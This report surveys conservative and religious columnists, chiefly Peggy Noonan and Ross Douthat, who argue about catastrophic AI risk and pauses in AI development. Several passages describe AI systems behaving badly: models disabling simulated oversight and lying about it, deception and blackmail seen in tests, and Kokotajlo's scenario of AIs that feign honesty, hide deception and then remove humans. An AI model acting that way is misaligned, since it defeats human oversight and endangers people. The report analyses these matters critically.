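# Conservative and Religious Columnists Who Took Catastrophic AI Risk Seriously

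## The risk, the writers and the terms of the argument

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes away human control. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about control of machines in the early decades of computing. Since 2023, several opinion writers who are on the political right or argue from Christian belief have taken up the subject, and some have called for AI development to slow down or stop. The best known are Peggy Noonan of the Wall Street Journal, and Ross Douthat and David Brooks, whose columns on AI ran in the New York Times. Catholic writers have argued over *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical (a formal teaching letter from a pope), and Evangelical and Orthodox Christians have written about AI as a spiritual danger. Many of the people these writers argue against belong to their own political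 coalition.

### Two routes to catastrophe

People could use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose, or an AI system could cause one that nobody wanted. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers both risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the work, and more than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The contributors do not all agree, but no other document comes closer to a shared reading of the evidence.

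In cases of misuse, the AI system does what its user wants, and the danger comes from the user's intentions. The usual example is a biological weapon. An attacker needs materials, as well as knowledge that normally takes years of training. General-purpose AI systems can supply some of that knowledge, including details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. The tests did not establish that the models would do so, and Bengio and colleagues add that it is hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting and handling materials still holds attackers back.

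Loss of control usually starts from misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. The system need not be malicious or conscious. Developers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing their goals line by line, so a system may learn a goal that only resembled the intended one during training. In one experiment, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a place, not to collect the coin, and researchers could not detect the mistake from its score while the coin stayed there.

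The worry is about a capable system that resists correction, and laboratories have also produced small versions of that. Researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some of the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about it when confronted. The instruction practically invited this behavior, and the setting was artificial. Bengio and colleagues write that for a real loss of control, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position from which it could do damage, such as access to cloud computing or a power grid. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems lacked the ability, partly because agents still failed at long tasks. They also reported that the length of time agents could work alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019,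 so such judgments go out of date quickly.

Some experts find human extinction by this route plausible. Others think that AI will never acquire the abilities it would need, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Much of the disagreement is about superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, because people could hardly count on outwitting such a system once it had escaped their control.

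By November 2026, AI systems were planning and carrying out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, and some matched or outperformed humans on tests of particular kinds of work, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The report found that criminal misuse of AI was already causing harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remained poorly understood.

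### The pause letter of March 2023

Noonan first called for a halt in response to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key company, and if the companies would not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check them. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

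The letter gave mixed reasons for a pause. It asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and whether automation should take even fulfilling jobs, and only then whether anyone should build nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, or risk losing control of civilization. A reader could sign because of the first two worries and give little thought to the rest. The letter also made a political claim, that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Noonan quoted that line with approval in *A Six-Month AI Pause?*, then asked for a pause of years instead of months.

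Bengio signed, as did the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. The count eventually reached 31,810, but it is a loose measure of support. In an FAQ posted on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that pranksters had added false names before the official release and that not every genuine signer agreed with the whole text.

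Other specialists mocked the idea. *Common Sense on AI* (2023), an early treatment of the subject from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group on the right, described experts as evenly split. It also reported a quip by Yann LeCun, another prize-winning AI scientist, that "Dog-like AI" would have to come before the "God-like" kind.

No pause followed the letter. Six months later, Albergotti (2023) observed in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only sped up. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) complained in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had admitted the danger and invested more heavily than before. He could point to government activity: President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England promising to cooperate on AI safety,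 and the European Parliament had passed the EU AI Act. Anthony Aguirre works for the institute that published the letter, and his list shows what happened after the letter, not what the letter caused. In 2025 the institute made a bigger demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. That statement has drawn 134,015 signatures.

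A six-month pause had few defenders even among people who feared the worst. *Pause For Thought*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2023 debate whose organizers could not find anyone to argue for it. Most participants thought companies would already need more than six months to prepare before training their next big model. Computer chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress might resume with a jump instead of in steps that researchers could study. The companies most concerned about safety would also be the most likely to comply, which would let the others catch up. Participants preferred a pause timed for just before systems become dangerous, one lasting until a regulator is in place, a total stop, or no pause at all. Because "AI pause" can mean any deliberate halt or slowdown in building more capable AI systems, a columnist who asks for one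 leaves much of the proposal unspecified, and a good argument for one version may not support another, or may even count against it.

### Why AI divides conservatives

Traditionalist conservatives think that people flourish within limits they did not choose, such as a body, a family, a place and the customs that come with it. Populists put workers and ordinary families ahead of large companies and the people who run them. Free-market conservatives want growth and distrust regulation. The tech right consists of technology founders and investors who are allied with the American right and favor rapid AI development. Its prominent members include the investors David Sacks and Marc Andreessen.

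In August 2026, Luke Nicastro sorted the same people slightly differently in The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*. He put religious and populist skeptics in one camp, technological optimists in another, and between them a large, persuadable middle that includes most elected Republicans and thinks about AI roughly as the Chamber of Commerce would. The middle usually sides with the optimists but makes minor concessions to the skeptics, such as asking data centers to pay extra for their electricity. Individuals move between camps. Musk signed the pause letter in 2023, yet Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* lists him with Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel on the technology side of a later quarrel.

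That quarrel was over a bill in the summer of 2025, in which Republicans in Congress proposed to bar states from passing laws specific to AI, first for ten years and then for five. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, praised the idea as a check on California. Mike Davis, an activist lawyer, went on the program of Steve Bannon, the populist broadcaster and former Trump adviser, and called it an "AI amnesty" for monopolists. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That margin overstates the populists' strength. According to an account in Transformer, everyone had realised by then that the measure lacked the votes to pass, so its remaining supporters would have had little reason to vote to keep it.

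An autumn 2025 essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, treats the dispute as a continuation of an old one. In the early 1960s the political theorist Frank Meyer argued for "fusionism", an alliance of libertarians and traditionalists, who disagreed about a great deal but both opposed communism and collectivist liberalism. The essay likens the tech right to the libertarians and the populist right to the traditionalists, and argues that they should stay allied against the progressive left. This may be sound electoral advice, but it does little to answer someone who believes AI might kill people on a vast scale, because a shared opponent is no reason to accept that risk.

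In *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, published in The New Atlantis, John Ehrett argues that the partnership between traditionalists and technologists was bound to fail because they hold rival views of what a human being is. Earlier enthusiasms such as the metaverse, he says, faded before anyone had to choose between those views. He thinks AI forces the choice because it affects so much of what traditionalists believe forms a person, including learning a skill slowly, listening to elders and supporting a family by work. Ehrett recalls chasing an investor down a hallway to ask which small businesses AI would create. The investor looked nonplussed, then said he had meant AI replacements for call centers.

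Conservatives disagree about the remedy as well as the diagnosis. Restraining AI companies takes government power, which free-market conservatives dislike on principle but populists are willing to use. In May 2026, more than 60 self-described America First leaders asked the White House in a letter to require government vetting of the most powerful AI systems before release. More than 30 of the signers were pastors, according to The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026).

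Most conservative complaints about AI, though, have little to do with catastrophe. Nicastro's skeptics worry about lost jobs, children talking to chatbots, damage to local communities and the power of a few companies. All of these worries could come true even if humanity survived and stayed in control of AI. Fewer writers fear catastrophe, and they often share these other worries, so it takes some care to tell which worry an argument depends on.

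### Religious and secular terms

The image of God is the Jewish and Christian teaching that every human has a God-given worth, whatever their abilities. For a believer, a machine that outperforms everyone does not reduce anyone's worth, though it may tempt other people to forget that worth. Idolatry means giving a made thing the trust or worship owed to God. Christian humanism is the view that human dignity rests on humans' relation to God, not on intelligence or usefulness.

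*A Conservative Approach to AGI*, an essay in The American Mind, a publication of the conservative Claremont Institute, applies this kind of religious language to the technical problem of giving AI good goals. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or surpass humans at any task.) The essay calls the problem "original sin in silicon". On its account, fallen humans may pass their flawed intentions on to the things they make. It also calls Silicon Valley's hopes a new religion, which is close to a charge of idolatry.

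The comparison with original sin supports the essay's call for limits, but it only partly fits the way these systems fail. The agent that ran past the coin did not inherit a vice from its trainers. They wanted something harmless and failed to convey it, and morally perfect trainers might have failed in the same way. The charge of idolatry has the opposite weakness, since it could be true of the builders even if their machines never hurt anyone. A religious premise can explain why a loss would matter, or why proud people might not stop in time, but how likely the loss is depends on the machines and institutions involved.

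Accelerationism is the view that people should build AI as fast as possible because delay does more harm than good. Effective altruism (EA) is a largely secular movement whose members try to do the most good by using evidence and expected value to compare causes. Some of them also accept longtermism, the view that we should give heavy weight to people who may live in the far future.

### The choice of cases

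This report covers regular opinion writers who are right of center or argue from religion, and who treat catastrophic AI risk as real. It leaves out politicians and organizers such as Bannon, except where a columnist responds to them, and conservatives who object to AI only because of its effects on jobs or schools. Because the writers were selected for taking the risk seriously, their agreement that it is serious is not evidence about whether the right as a whole is moving toward that view.

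A column can show that an argument was made, but not how many people share it. The same is true of an activist group's claims. Humans First, chaired by Amy Kremer, a prominent signer of the May 2026 letter, presents itself as the voice of President Trump's base, but Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) cites sources familiar with the administration who said that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House. Polls are a better guide to how many people agree. According to The American Conservative, majorities of Americans think that AI's risks outweigh its benefits and support regulating it, while survey results differ on whether conservatives are slightly friendlier to the technology than liberals or hardly different from them.

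## Peggy Noonan's case for a pause of years, 2023–2026

Peggy Noonan wrote speeches for Ronald Reagan and won the 2017 Pulitzer Prize for commentary. She is not a technologist, and in her Wall Street Journal columns on AI she mostly reports what people in the industry have said and then judges them. In March 2023 she wanted AI development to stop for several years. By February 2026 she wondered whether there was anywhere safe to run, and she did not ask anyone to stop development. That autumn she returned to the idea of a pause, in a narrower form.

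### March 2023: the makers and their record

Noonan wrote *A Six-Month AI Pause?* within days of the pause letter's release. Without the insults, her argument runs like this:

1. The makers of advanced AI do not understand, past a certain point, how it does what it does, and nobody knows how to regulate it.
2. These makers are the same people who built the internet's biggest companies, and they alone are now setting AI's moral limits.
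3. Those companies hid or tolerated the harm that their earlier products did.
4. AI will be "as benign or malignant as its creators".
5. So the makers should not decide alone. Development should stop for a few years while a "World Congress" works out what to do.

Noonan's main evidence that AI's makers didn't understand it was a conversation between Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. The chatbot told Roose that it wanted to be free and powerful, described fantasies of hacking computers, declared its love for him and pressed him to leave his marriage. Chatbots learn from human writing, including many stories about machines that want to be free, so the transcript is poor evidence that Bing wanted anything. It is better evidence for Noonan's point that Microsoft had released a product without knowing how it would behave. She also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer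 of modern AI methods, who had just told CBS News it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity.

Her strongest example from the companies' record is Instagram. As the Journal had reported, Facebook knew from its own research that Instagram was toxic for some teenage girls, kept the research secret and changed almost nothing. Her case against Google is a list of accusations about monopoly, user data, advertising auctions and other matters. She never mentions OpenAI, which made GPT-4 and was then in the lead. OpenAI had no history in social media, so the record she relies on applies to it rather poorly.

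She also described Silicon Valley's leaders as "more or less figures of the left, not the right", and thought this had always affected their decisions. Few people would describe them that way in 2026, now that the tech right is part of the Republican coalition. If their politics had been what alarmed her, their move to the right should have calmed her. Instead she grew more alarmed, and in later columns she criticizes them for their ambition and wealth.

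The argument is in tension with itself, because if the makers neither understand nor control their systems, it is hard to see why the systems would resemble them. A careless and greedy engineer might happen to train something harmless, and a kind one might train something deadly, just as the coin-collecting agent went wrong under trainers who meant no harm.

A milder version of the premise about character is easier to defend. The makers' character affects how much danger they will accept, including how long they test a model before release, whether they publish bad results, and whether they stop when a test goes wrong. Instagram is good evidence about such choices, because a company that withheld its own research once may do it again. On this reading, bad character makes a catastrophe more likely, but one could still happen even if the makers had good character.

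Noonan's case for outside control depends on only part of the premise. A company that profits from a favorable result should not grade its own safety tests, and this is true even of decent companies, which is why honest firms hire outside auditors. Her claim that some tech leaders are sociopaths adds nothing here. Her case for a pause does not depend on the premise at all. If nobody understands these systems, time to study them is worth having, whoever makes them. But she does need some reason to think that people would use the time well, and she does not explain what the World Congress would decide or what discovery would end the pause. The worry that better chips would bring a sudden jump in AI capabilities when work resumed also applies more strongly to a pause of years than to one of six months.

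The premise about character is needed only to conclude that AI would be safe in the hands of better people. Noonan never draws that conclusion, but a reader who thinks the trouble with AI is Mark Zuckerberg might well draw it, and might then relax on hearing that a laboratory's founders are thoughtful and worried.

### April 2023: the bitten apple and the China objection

Three weeks later, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Garden of Eden*, Noonan turned from the companies' record to their motives. Apple's logo had bothered her for years because the bite reminded her of Genesis, where the serpent promises Eve that the fruit will make her God's equal. She follows Augustine in reading this as a story about pride, the craving for "undue exaltation". Steve Jobs had told his biographer that the bite looked better because the apple resembled a cherry without it. Noonan grants that Jobs meant no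 warning, but suggests that he was unknowingly expressing what Carl Jung called the collective unconscious, a claim that is hard to test against evidence.

Noonan claims that the people who create and fund AI want, "possibly unconsciously", to be God. In support, she cites a Financial Times article by the investor Ian Hogarth, who warned that "God-like AI" could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. But Hogarth was describing the machine, and his fear that it will have godlike powers doesn't show that he wants them himself. She also quotes Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, who boasted that his new Bing would make Google "dance". That boast shows rivalry, which is a lesser vice than wanting to be God.

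Hogarth observed that most people working in the field understand the danger. They may carry on out of pride, since people with a high opinion of themselves easily believe that they can handle what would be fatal in other hands. They may also want money or fear losing to a competitor. Hogarth's own explanation was that the speed of progress pulls his colleagues along, and Noonan accepts this too, blaming "mindless momentum" as well as pride. She does not try to separate the two, though they call for different remedies, since rules that bind every company equally would do far more about momentum than about pride.

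The Eden story also fits poorly with the request for a pause. In March, Noonan treated the problem as ignorance, which a few years of study might reduce. Eve's offense was eating what God had forbidden, and waiting would not have put it right. If developing AI "is biting the apple", as Noonan writes, the natural demand is for a permanent ban. She asks for less, or at least for something vaguer, writing that AI must be "curbed or stopped" and that its future cannot rest with Silicon Valley.

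Preachers could use the story without deciding what it meant for policy. Preaching Today's *A.I. in the Garden of Eden* offers the column, which it dates to 20 April 2023, as a sermon illustration. The editors kept the apple, the wish to be God and Hogarth's warning, but left out the attacks on named executives, the call to curb AI and the passage about China. They also added a line saying that tech workers are "stealthily" taking a bite, which makes the motive sound furtive, though Noonan thought it might be unconscious.

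Noonan complained that China came up in every conversation in which she argued for curbing AI. She replied by asking whether Americans should start killing people and harvesting their organs for transplant if China does. The comparison works for acts that are wrong whoever commits them, but most people who bring up China worry that a country that stops AI development on its own will be at the mercy of one that continues. Organ harvesting gives the Chinese government no power over Americans, whereas a long lead in AI might, through better weapons or cyberattacks.

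Noonan's own March column contains a better answer. If the technology's complexity "defeats control", winning the race brings no advantage, because the winner cannot control the system either, and one that escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai would be as dangerous to Beijing as to Washington. This argument addresses misalignment, but not a system that the Chinese government could control and chose to use. Preventing that would require an agreement between the two countries. The World Congress is a gesture in that direction, but Noonan does not discuss how either side would check that the other had stopped.

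### The free-market replies

John Tamny answered her by name in RealClearMarkets' *Contra Peggy Noonan, There Are No Business "Gods"*. He recalled that Apple's share offering in 1980 was the biggest since Ford's, but that less than 17 years later the company was close to bankruptcy and Michael Dell thought it should shut down and return the shareholders' money. Tamny argued that success in technology does not last, so nobody in the business is a god. But Noonan had said that they wish to be gods, and they can wish that and still fail. Tamny's point has some force against the fear that a few companies will dominate forever, but it does little against the fear of catastrophe. A company need not stay on top for long to release something that cannot be recalled, and one that expects to lose its lead soon has more reason to hurry.

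Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution made a fuller case against a pause in R Street's *Stop the AI Pause*. The first two institutes favor free markets, while Brookings is nearer the center. They were answering the pause letter, not Noonan, but a pause of years would multiply most of the harms they describe. All three had served on a Chamber of Commerce commission on AI, which heard at the Cleveland Clinic about using AI to detect strokes, heart attacks and cancers earlier and to develop new treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. They also expected AI to improve nuclear reactors and help make fusion power practical. A pause could delay all of this. They thought that existing civil rights and consumer protection law, and agencies' power to recall defective products, could probably manage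 the risks, and that courts and regulators could develop new tools as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". They also argued that a halt by democracies alone would erode their lead over China.

Noonan says almost nothing about the benefits lost to a pause, and her columns don't compare the deaths it would cause with the ones it might prevent. Anyone who asks for a pause should make at least a rough comparison, because people who die when a treatment arrives three years late are victims of the pause.

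Her argument is stronger on whether existing law is adequate. Social media companies were subject to consumer protection and competition law, and by her account the country still ended up with addicted users and damaged childhoods. Waiting for actual problems is sensible when the first ones are small enough to learn from, but not if the first serious failure might kill a large part of humanity. She quotes Hogarth's forecast that governments would probably not wake up until there had been a catastrophe. Humans have repeatedly overcome war, famine and disease, as R Street adds, but none of these could outwit them.

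The argument about China draws on the Cold War, when the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with them. This history is a good argument for inspections but less clearly one for racing, since the United States had ended its own offensive program in 1969 and did not restart it. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole also objected to a proposal for airstrikes on rogue data centers, made in Time magazine by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Noonan approvingly quoted the same article's criticism of Nadella but not its proposal for airstrikes. A worldwide pause would still need some means of enforcement, and in 2023 she did not name a less violent one.

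### August 2025: jobs and the fight over profits

Two years later, Noonan focused on the danger of unemployment. In *AI Is Here, and a Quiet Havoc Has Begun*, she collected signs that AI had started to replace office workers. New economics PhDs were struggling to find jobs. McKinsey had cut staff and expected to have an AI agent for every human employee. She relied most on John Ellis, a newsletter writer who regularly drove past the law firms, banks and insurance offices of Fairfield County, Connecticut, and guessed that they would employ 10 to 25 percent fewer people within two or three years.

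The evidence is suggestive at best. Noonan notes that news reports attributed the weak July jobs figures more to tariffs and general uncertainty than to AI. Ellis's numbers are one man's estimate. She also asked ChatGPT whether she was right that AI would cause significant job losses, and it said she probably was, but chatbots tend to agree with leading questions. She was more wary when ChatGPT recommended sharing AI's profits, remarking that it had picked up the idea from opinion writers.

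The column does not discuss catastrophic risk, although its source does. Noonan cites *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April by the AI Futures Project, for its predictions that AI would automate coding in early 2026 and that its effects would exceed those of the industrial revolution. She does not mention that in one of the scenario's two endings, a misaligned AI exterminates humanity.

She closed by predicting that the costs of AI would force a debate about sharing its profits. The owners would resist, and populists of the left and right who had once wanted to turn social media companies into public utilities would unite against them. She expected this to become one of the great political battles of the late 2020s. It may, but sharing the profits is a different cause from the pause she called for in 2023, and could work against it. The companies will have profits to share only if they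 keep building and selling AI, so people who lived partly on AI dividends would have a reason to vote against a pause.

### February 2026: the tsunami

In *Brace Yourself for the AI Tsunami*, Noonan imagines people on a beach who see a wave coming and think, among other things, "We can't stop it." She gathers a week's worth of alarming remarks from the industry, of very uneven quality. She repeats, without evidence, one executive's remark to a podcaster that AI models might be getting a little angry. Most of the column, though, comes from two essays.

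The longer essay is by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) set out five kinds of risk, including AI systems that develop misaligned goals, individuals who use AI to make biological or cyber weapons, and governments that use it to impose a global tyranny. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes his estimate that AI might disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and his warning of a serious risk of a biological attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". Lockwood quotes a passage in which Amodei adds that AI may be only a year or two from building its own next generation without human help.

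Amodei sells the technology he warns about, so his warning that it will soon outdo everyone also advertises it. But some of what he wrote runs against his interest. He named AI companies as a danger because they control the data centers and the expertise and may influence hundreds of millions of users. He also wrote that civilization faces a trap because AI is "such a glittering prize" that it is very hard to restrain at all. Quartz took this to mean that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down.

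That is very close to what Noonan had concluded in 2023, and it does not depend on anyone's bad character, since conscientious people running a laboratory would face the same prize and the same rivals. Yet Noonan used neither passage. She took from Amodei the speed of progress, the fear of biological weapons, and the deception and blackmail that testers had seen in AI models. She also noticed an undertone of self-protection in the essay, the kind of warning that "offloads responsibility", and wondered whether the wish to help humanity was still uppermost in the minds of AI's creators. She took that question from Ross Douthat's interview with Amodei that week. She left out his remedies, such as export controls on advanced chips and legal limits on AI surveillance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, had thought the remedies were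 the better reason to read the essay.

The other essay was "Something Big Is Happening", a post on X by Matt Shumer, an AI executive and investor. It reportedly drew more than 80 million views, according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*. Shumer wrote that the newest models could do his job and seemed to show judgment, and that AI was now helping to create itself. He argued that earlier waves of automation had left displaced workers other jobs to move into, but that AI is a general substitute for mental work and will also be improving at whatever they retrain for. Fortune's *Something big is happening in AI* (2026) rebutted the essay and agreed with little beyond its title. Noonan spent about half her column on Shumer's essay and raised no objections. The blog post *Peak AI Panic is Back* (2026) complained that by the end she was merely paraphrasing him.

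Shumer advised readers to learn the tools at once and use them in their real work. This may be prudent for each worker, but workers who follow the advice speed up what Noonan had wanted to stop, and she passes it on without comment. Her imagery had also changed, from a bitten apple in 2023, which implies a human act, to a tsunami, which nobody causes and no congress can postpone. At the end of the column she asks whether the creators are in control or their creation is, and looks for higher ground. A pause would come too late if the creation were already in control, but she does not know that it is, and her uncertainty is as good a reason to ask for a pause as it was three years earlier.

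### Autumn 2026: the pause returns

Noonan (2026) opened her column of 15 October, "History Raises Its Eyebrows at the Week in AI", by asking what AI was invented to do. Years earlier, a host in Kansas had told her why Americans turn up the air conditioning on a pleasant summer day: "Because we can." She thinks people built AI for much the same reason, along with the will to power, the desire for wealth and the pleasure scientists take in solving a hard problem. This time she says AI's benefits are real, and she gives an example of the risk, a hacked power grid that leaves Chicago without full service for months. A declared purpose would not make a technology safe, as the atomic bomb shows. With one, people would at least know when they had built enough, and AI's makers have no such stopping point.

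Noonan published another column in November, after a run of technical failures at Microsoft, several banks, the air traffic system and the National Security Agency. The Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報) summarized it in *WSJ知名專欄作家努南警告AI危機迫近 2027年恐成失控轉捩點* (2026). According to the summary, Noonan acknowledged that the government had found no evidence of a coordinated cyberattack, but thought that the outages might be only the beginning of an AI crisis and that 2027 could be the year when out-of-control AI starts to spread. An executive at a large AI company told her to expect two or three rough years, after which AI would have learned to patch weaknesses faster than attackers could find them. She replied that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl could happen in the meantime.

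The outages are weak support for this. *Tech Paranoia Intensifies After Outages Roil Public Trust* (Stone, Gallagher and Robertson, 2026) reported no sign that the outages were connected or malicious. *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once* (Thompson, 2026) blamed a mixture of AI attackers, neglected old systems and hurried software fixes that broke things. That account involves AI, but not necessarily an AI system that has escaped human control. Noonan's reply to the executive does not depend on the outages, though, because even if defenders win in the end, people can die before they do.

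She also reported, again according to 星島日報, that voters had backed limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local referendums, which she took partly as an attempt to slow AI down. Data centers are noisy, use a lot of water and electricity and employ few people, so it is unclear from the votes alone how many voters were worried about catastrophe. Professionals and the wealthy seemed calmer, and a friend of hers thought this was because their retirement savings depend heavily on AI companies. If the friend is right, the profit-sharing Noonan foresaw in 2025 could make everyone else calmer too.

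She listed three measures, which she credited to safety experts and people in the industry: a pause on research into AI that improves itself, limits on computing power, and a halt to some other research until safeguards get better. She wanted law and audits to enforce them. This proposal is much better than her 2023 one because it identifies the work that should stop, gives a rough condition for resuming it, and would make sense even if every AI executive had good intentions. But American laws and auditors can bind only companies under American jurisdiction, so the proposal needs a good answer about China even more than the World Congress did, and the comparison with organ harvesting doesn't provide one.

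## Ross Douthat and David Brooks on AI, humanism and the soul

Ross Douthat, a Catholic conservative, wrote a column for the New York Times until 2026. Noonan tends to collect the industry's warnings and judge the people who give them, while Douthat has tried harder to decide whether the warnings are true. David Brooks, a moderate conservative who also wrote for the Times, has mainly asked whether AI will leave humans anything that is theirs alone. Both men ask what a human being is, and the answer affects what anyone can say against replacing humanity with something smarter.

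### Reports from a new world

In *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, Douthat (2026), who had been reading a history of the conquistadors, compared AI with the Americas as Europeans knew them in the early 1500s. The column first ran in the Times on 31 January as *Pay More Attention to A.I.* In the years after Columbus, Europeans knew that he had found something but not what it was. It could have been a chain of islands, a route to China or an unknown continent, and some people hoped for the Fountain of Youth or the return of Christ. They learned about it from adventurers who needed money for the next voyage and had reason to exaggerate the gold.

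Douthat hears forecasts about AI that differ as widely as guesses about the Americas did in 1500. Some people tell him AI will matter about as much as the internet, which he likens to finding another Canaries or Azores, only bigger and more profitable. Others expect something on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, the equivalent of whole continents over which empires would rise and fall. Still others think humans will merge with their machines or be killed by them, and he compares these people to Ponce de León looking for the Fountain of Youth. The people who expected continents were right about the Americas, but Douthat adds that nobody could have been certain of this in 1500, and that the middle forecast may not be the right one for AI.

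The comparison best describes Douthat's own position. He does not code, has no background in technology and lives far from the Bay Area, so he depends on witnesses who contradict one another. But he gives readers no advice on how to weigh their accounts, and even a European in 1500 could have asked which travelers stood to gain from their stories and looked at what the ships brought home. An investor who predicts that AI will be enormous is promoting his own holdings. A researcher who leaves a leading company to warn people about it has less to gain, though he may still have a reputation tied to his forecast.

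Douthat does offer one piece of evidence that readers can check. He invites anyone who suspects hype to visit Moltbook, a forum where AI agents talk to one another, debate consciousness, invent religions and discuss how to conceal things from humans. These conversations support his claim that something strange is going on. But like the Bing chatbot's talk of freedom, they are poor evidence of what the agents want, and they do not show that the agents could hide anything.

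A bigger problem is that Douthat compares his readers to the Europeans. He writes that the discovery of the Americas transformed the world but left the basics of human life as they were. That may be true of Spain, but disease and conquest killed most of the indigenous people, and the survivors lost control of their land. Douthat grants that some decisions of the period were morally disastrous, yet he treats this outcome as the moderate one, well short of apocalypse. If AI comes to outperform humans at nearly everything, our position may be more like that of the indigenous people. Someone could accept Douthat's middle forecast and still expect a catastrophe for humans.

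Unlike the Americas, superintelligence will exist only if people build it. The comparison therefore also takes for granted one of the points in dispute, whether to build it at all.

Douthat thinks that decisions made about AI now could have effects far into the future, but says he cannot tell readers exactly what those decisions should be. He asks them only to turn some of their attention from Donald Trump, Iran and the Epstein files to AI. His uncertainty is enough to justify this, since following the subject takes little effort and ignorance might do great harm. It would probably justify more. People who cannot tell which forecast is right can still support measures that would be worth having under any of them, such as outside tests of powerful models before release. If AI turned out to be another internet, the tests would have wasted some money and time. Meanwhile, the AI companies are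 going ahead, so a public that follows the subject but asks for nothing leaves the decisions to them.

The blogger Freddie deBoer objected even to Douthat's request for attention. In *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?*, he called the column's Times headline "plaintive, wounded, yearning" and pointed out that the media had talked about little besides AI for three years. He argued that if AI really transforms human life, nobody will need persuading that it has happened. His point about the amount of coverage is fair, but his argument applies to a change that has already taken place. Douthat was writing about one that might be on its way, and a warning is useful only before the event is obvious to everyone.

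Within a couple of weeks Douthat felt that events had backed him up. In *The left need sharper AI politics*, he wrote that new AI releases had rattled the stock market, and he criticized progressives who dismissed AI and had lost touch with how fast it was moving. The market's reaction reflected investors' worries about profits and jobs, which fit the forecast of continents and that of the Fountain of Youth equally well. In *How Fast Can A.I. Change the Workplace?*, Douthat (2026) thought it impossible to deny that AI tools could eventually replace a lot of human jobs, but he left open whether people inside what he called the "hype loop" were right about the speed, and whether employment would change fundamentally or only reshuffle.

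### Questions for the people who build it

In May 2025 Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. Kokotajlo had helped write *AI 2027*, the scenario that Noonan later used for its predictions about work. Much of the transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), is about the part she left out, in which AI kills everyone. Douthat said that reading the scenario had given him about two hours of dark thoughts before he turned his attention to tariffs, the new pope and his children.

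A few weeks earlier, Douthat had written about a different kind of extinction in *An Age of Extinction is Coming, Here's How to Survive*. The essay describes people giving up friendship, romance, art and local news for online substitutes that are worse but more distracting. AI companions and falling birth rates are part of this account, as Reason's *Ross Douthat* (2025) notes in introducing a conversation with him about the essay. The essay doesn't involve machines killing people, as Kokotajlo's scenario does.

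Kokotajlo explained how this might happen. A company grades its AI systems on how impressive their research is and adds some training in honesty. It can't look inside the systems to check whether they are honest, so it can only penalize the lies it catches. The systems therefore learn to do well at research and to appear good without necessarily being good. Once they have taken over the company's AI research, some employees notice signs of deception, and the company chooses a quick fix that hides the problem. Rivalry with China then pushes the government to deploy the systems throughout the economy and the military. They cooperate until they control enough physical power to stop pretending, and then they remove the humans, who have become an obstacle to further expansion.

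Douthat said that he doubted the timetable more than the eventual outcome. Years of writing about things like zoning had taught him that land and supply chains slow everything down. He guessed that it would take five to ten years to go from a superintelligence's design for a robot plumber to large numbers of factories making them. Kokotajlo expected it to go much faster, because governments afraid of China would create special zones without red tape. He also said that taking five years instead of one would not help much if the AI systems spent all five successfully deceiving everybody. This dismisses the extra time too quickly, because a system that has to keep up a deception for five years has more chances to slip. Kokotajlo himself welcomed the fact that today's models already lie, since this gives researchers a small version of the problem to study.

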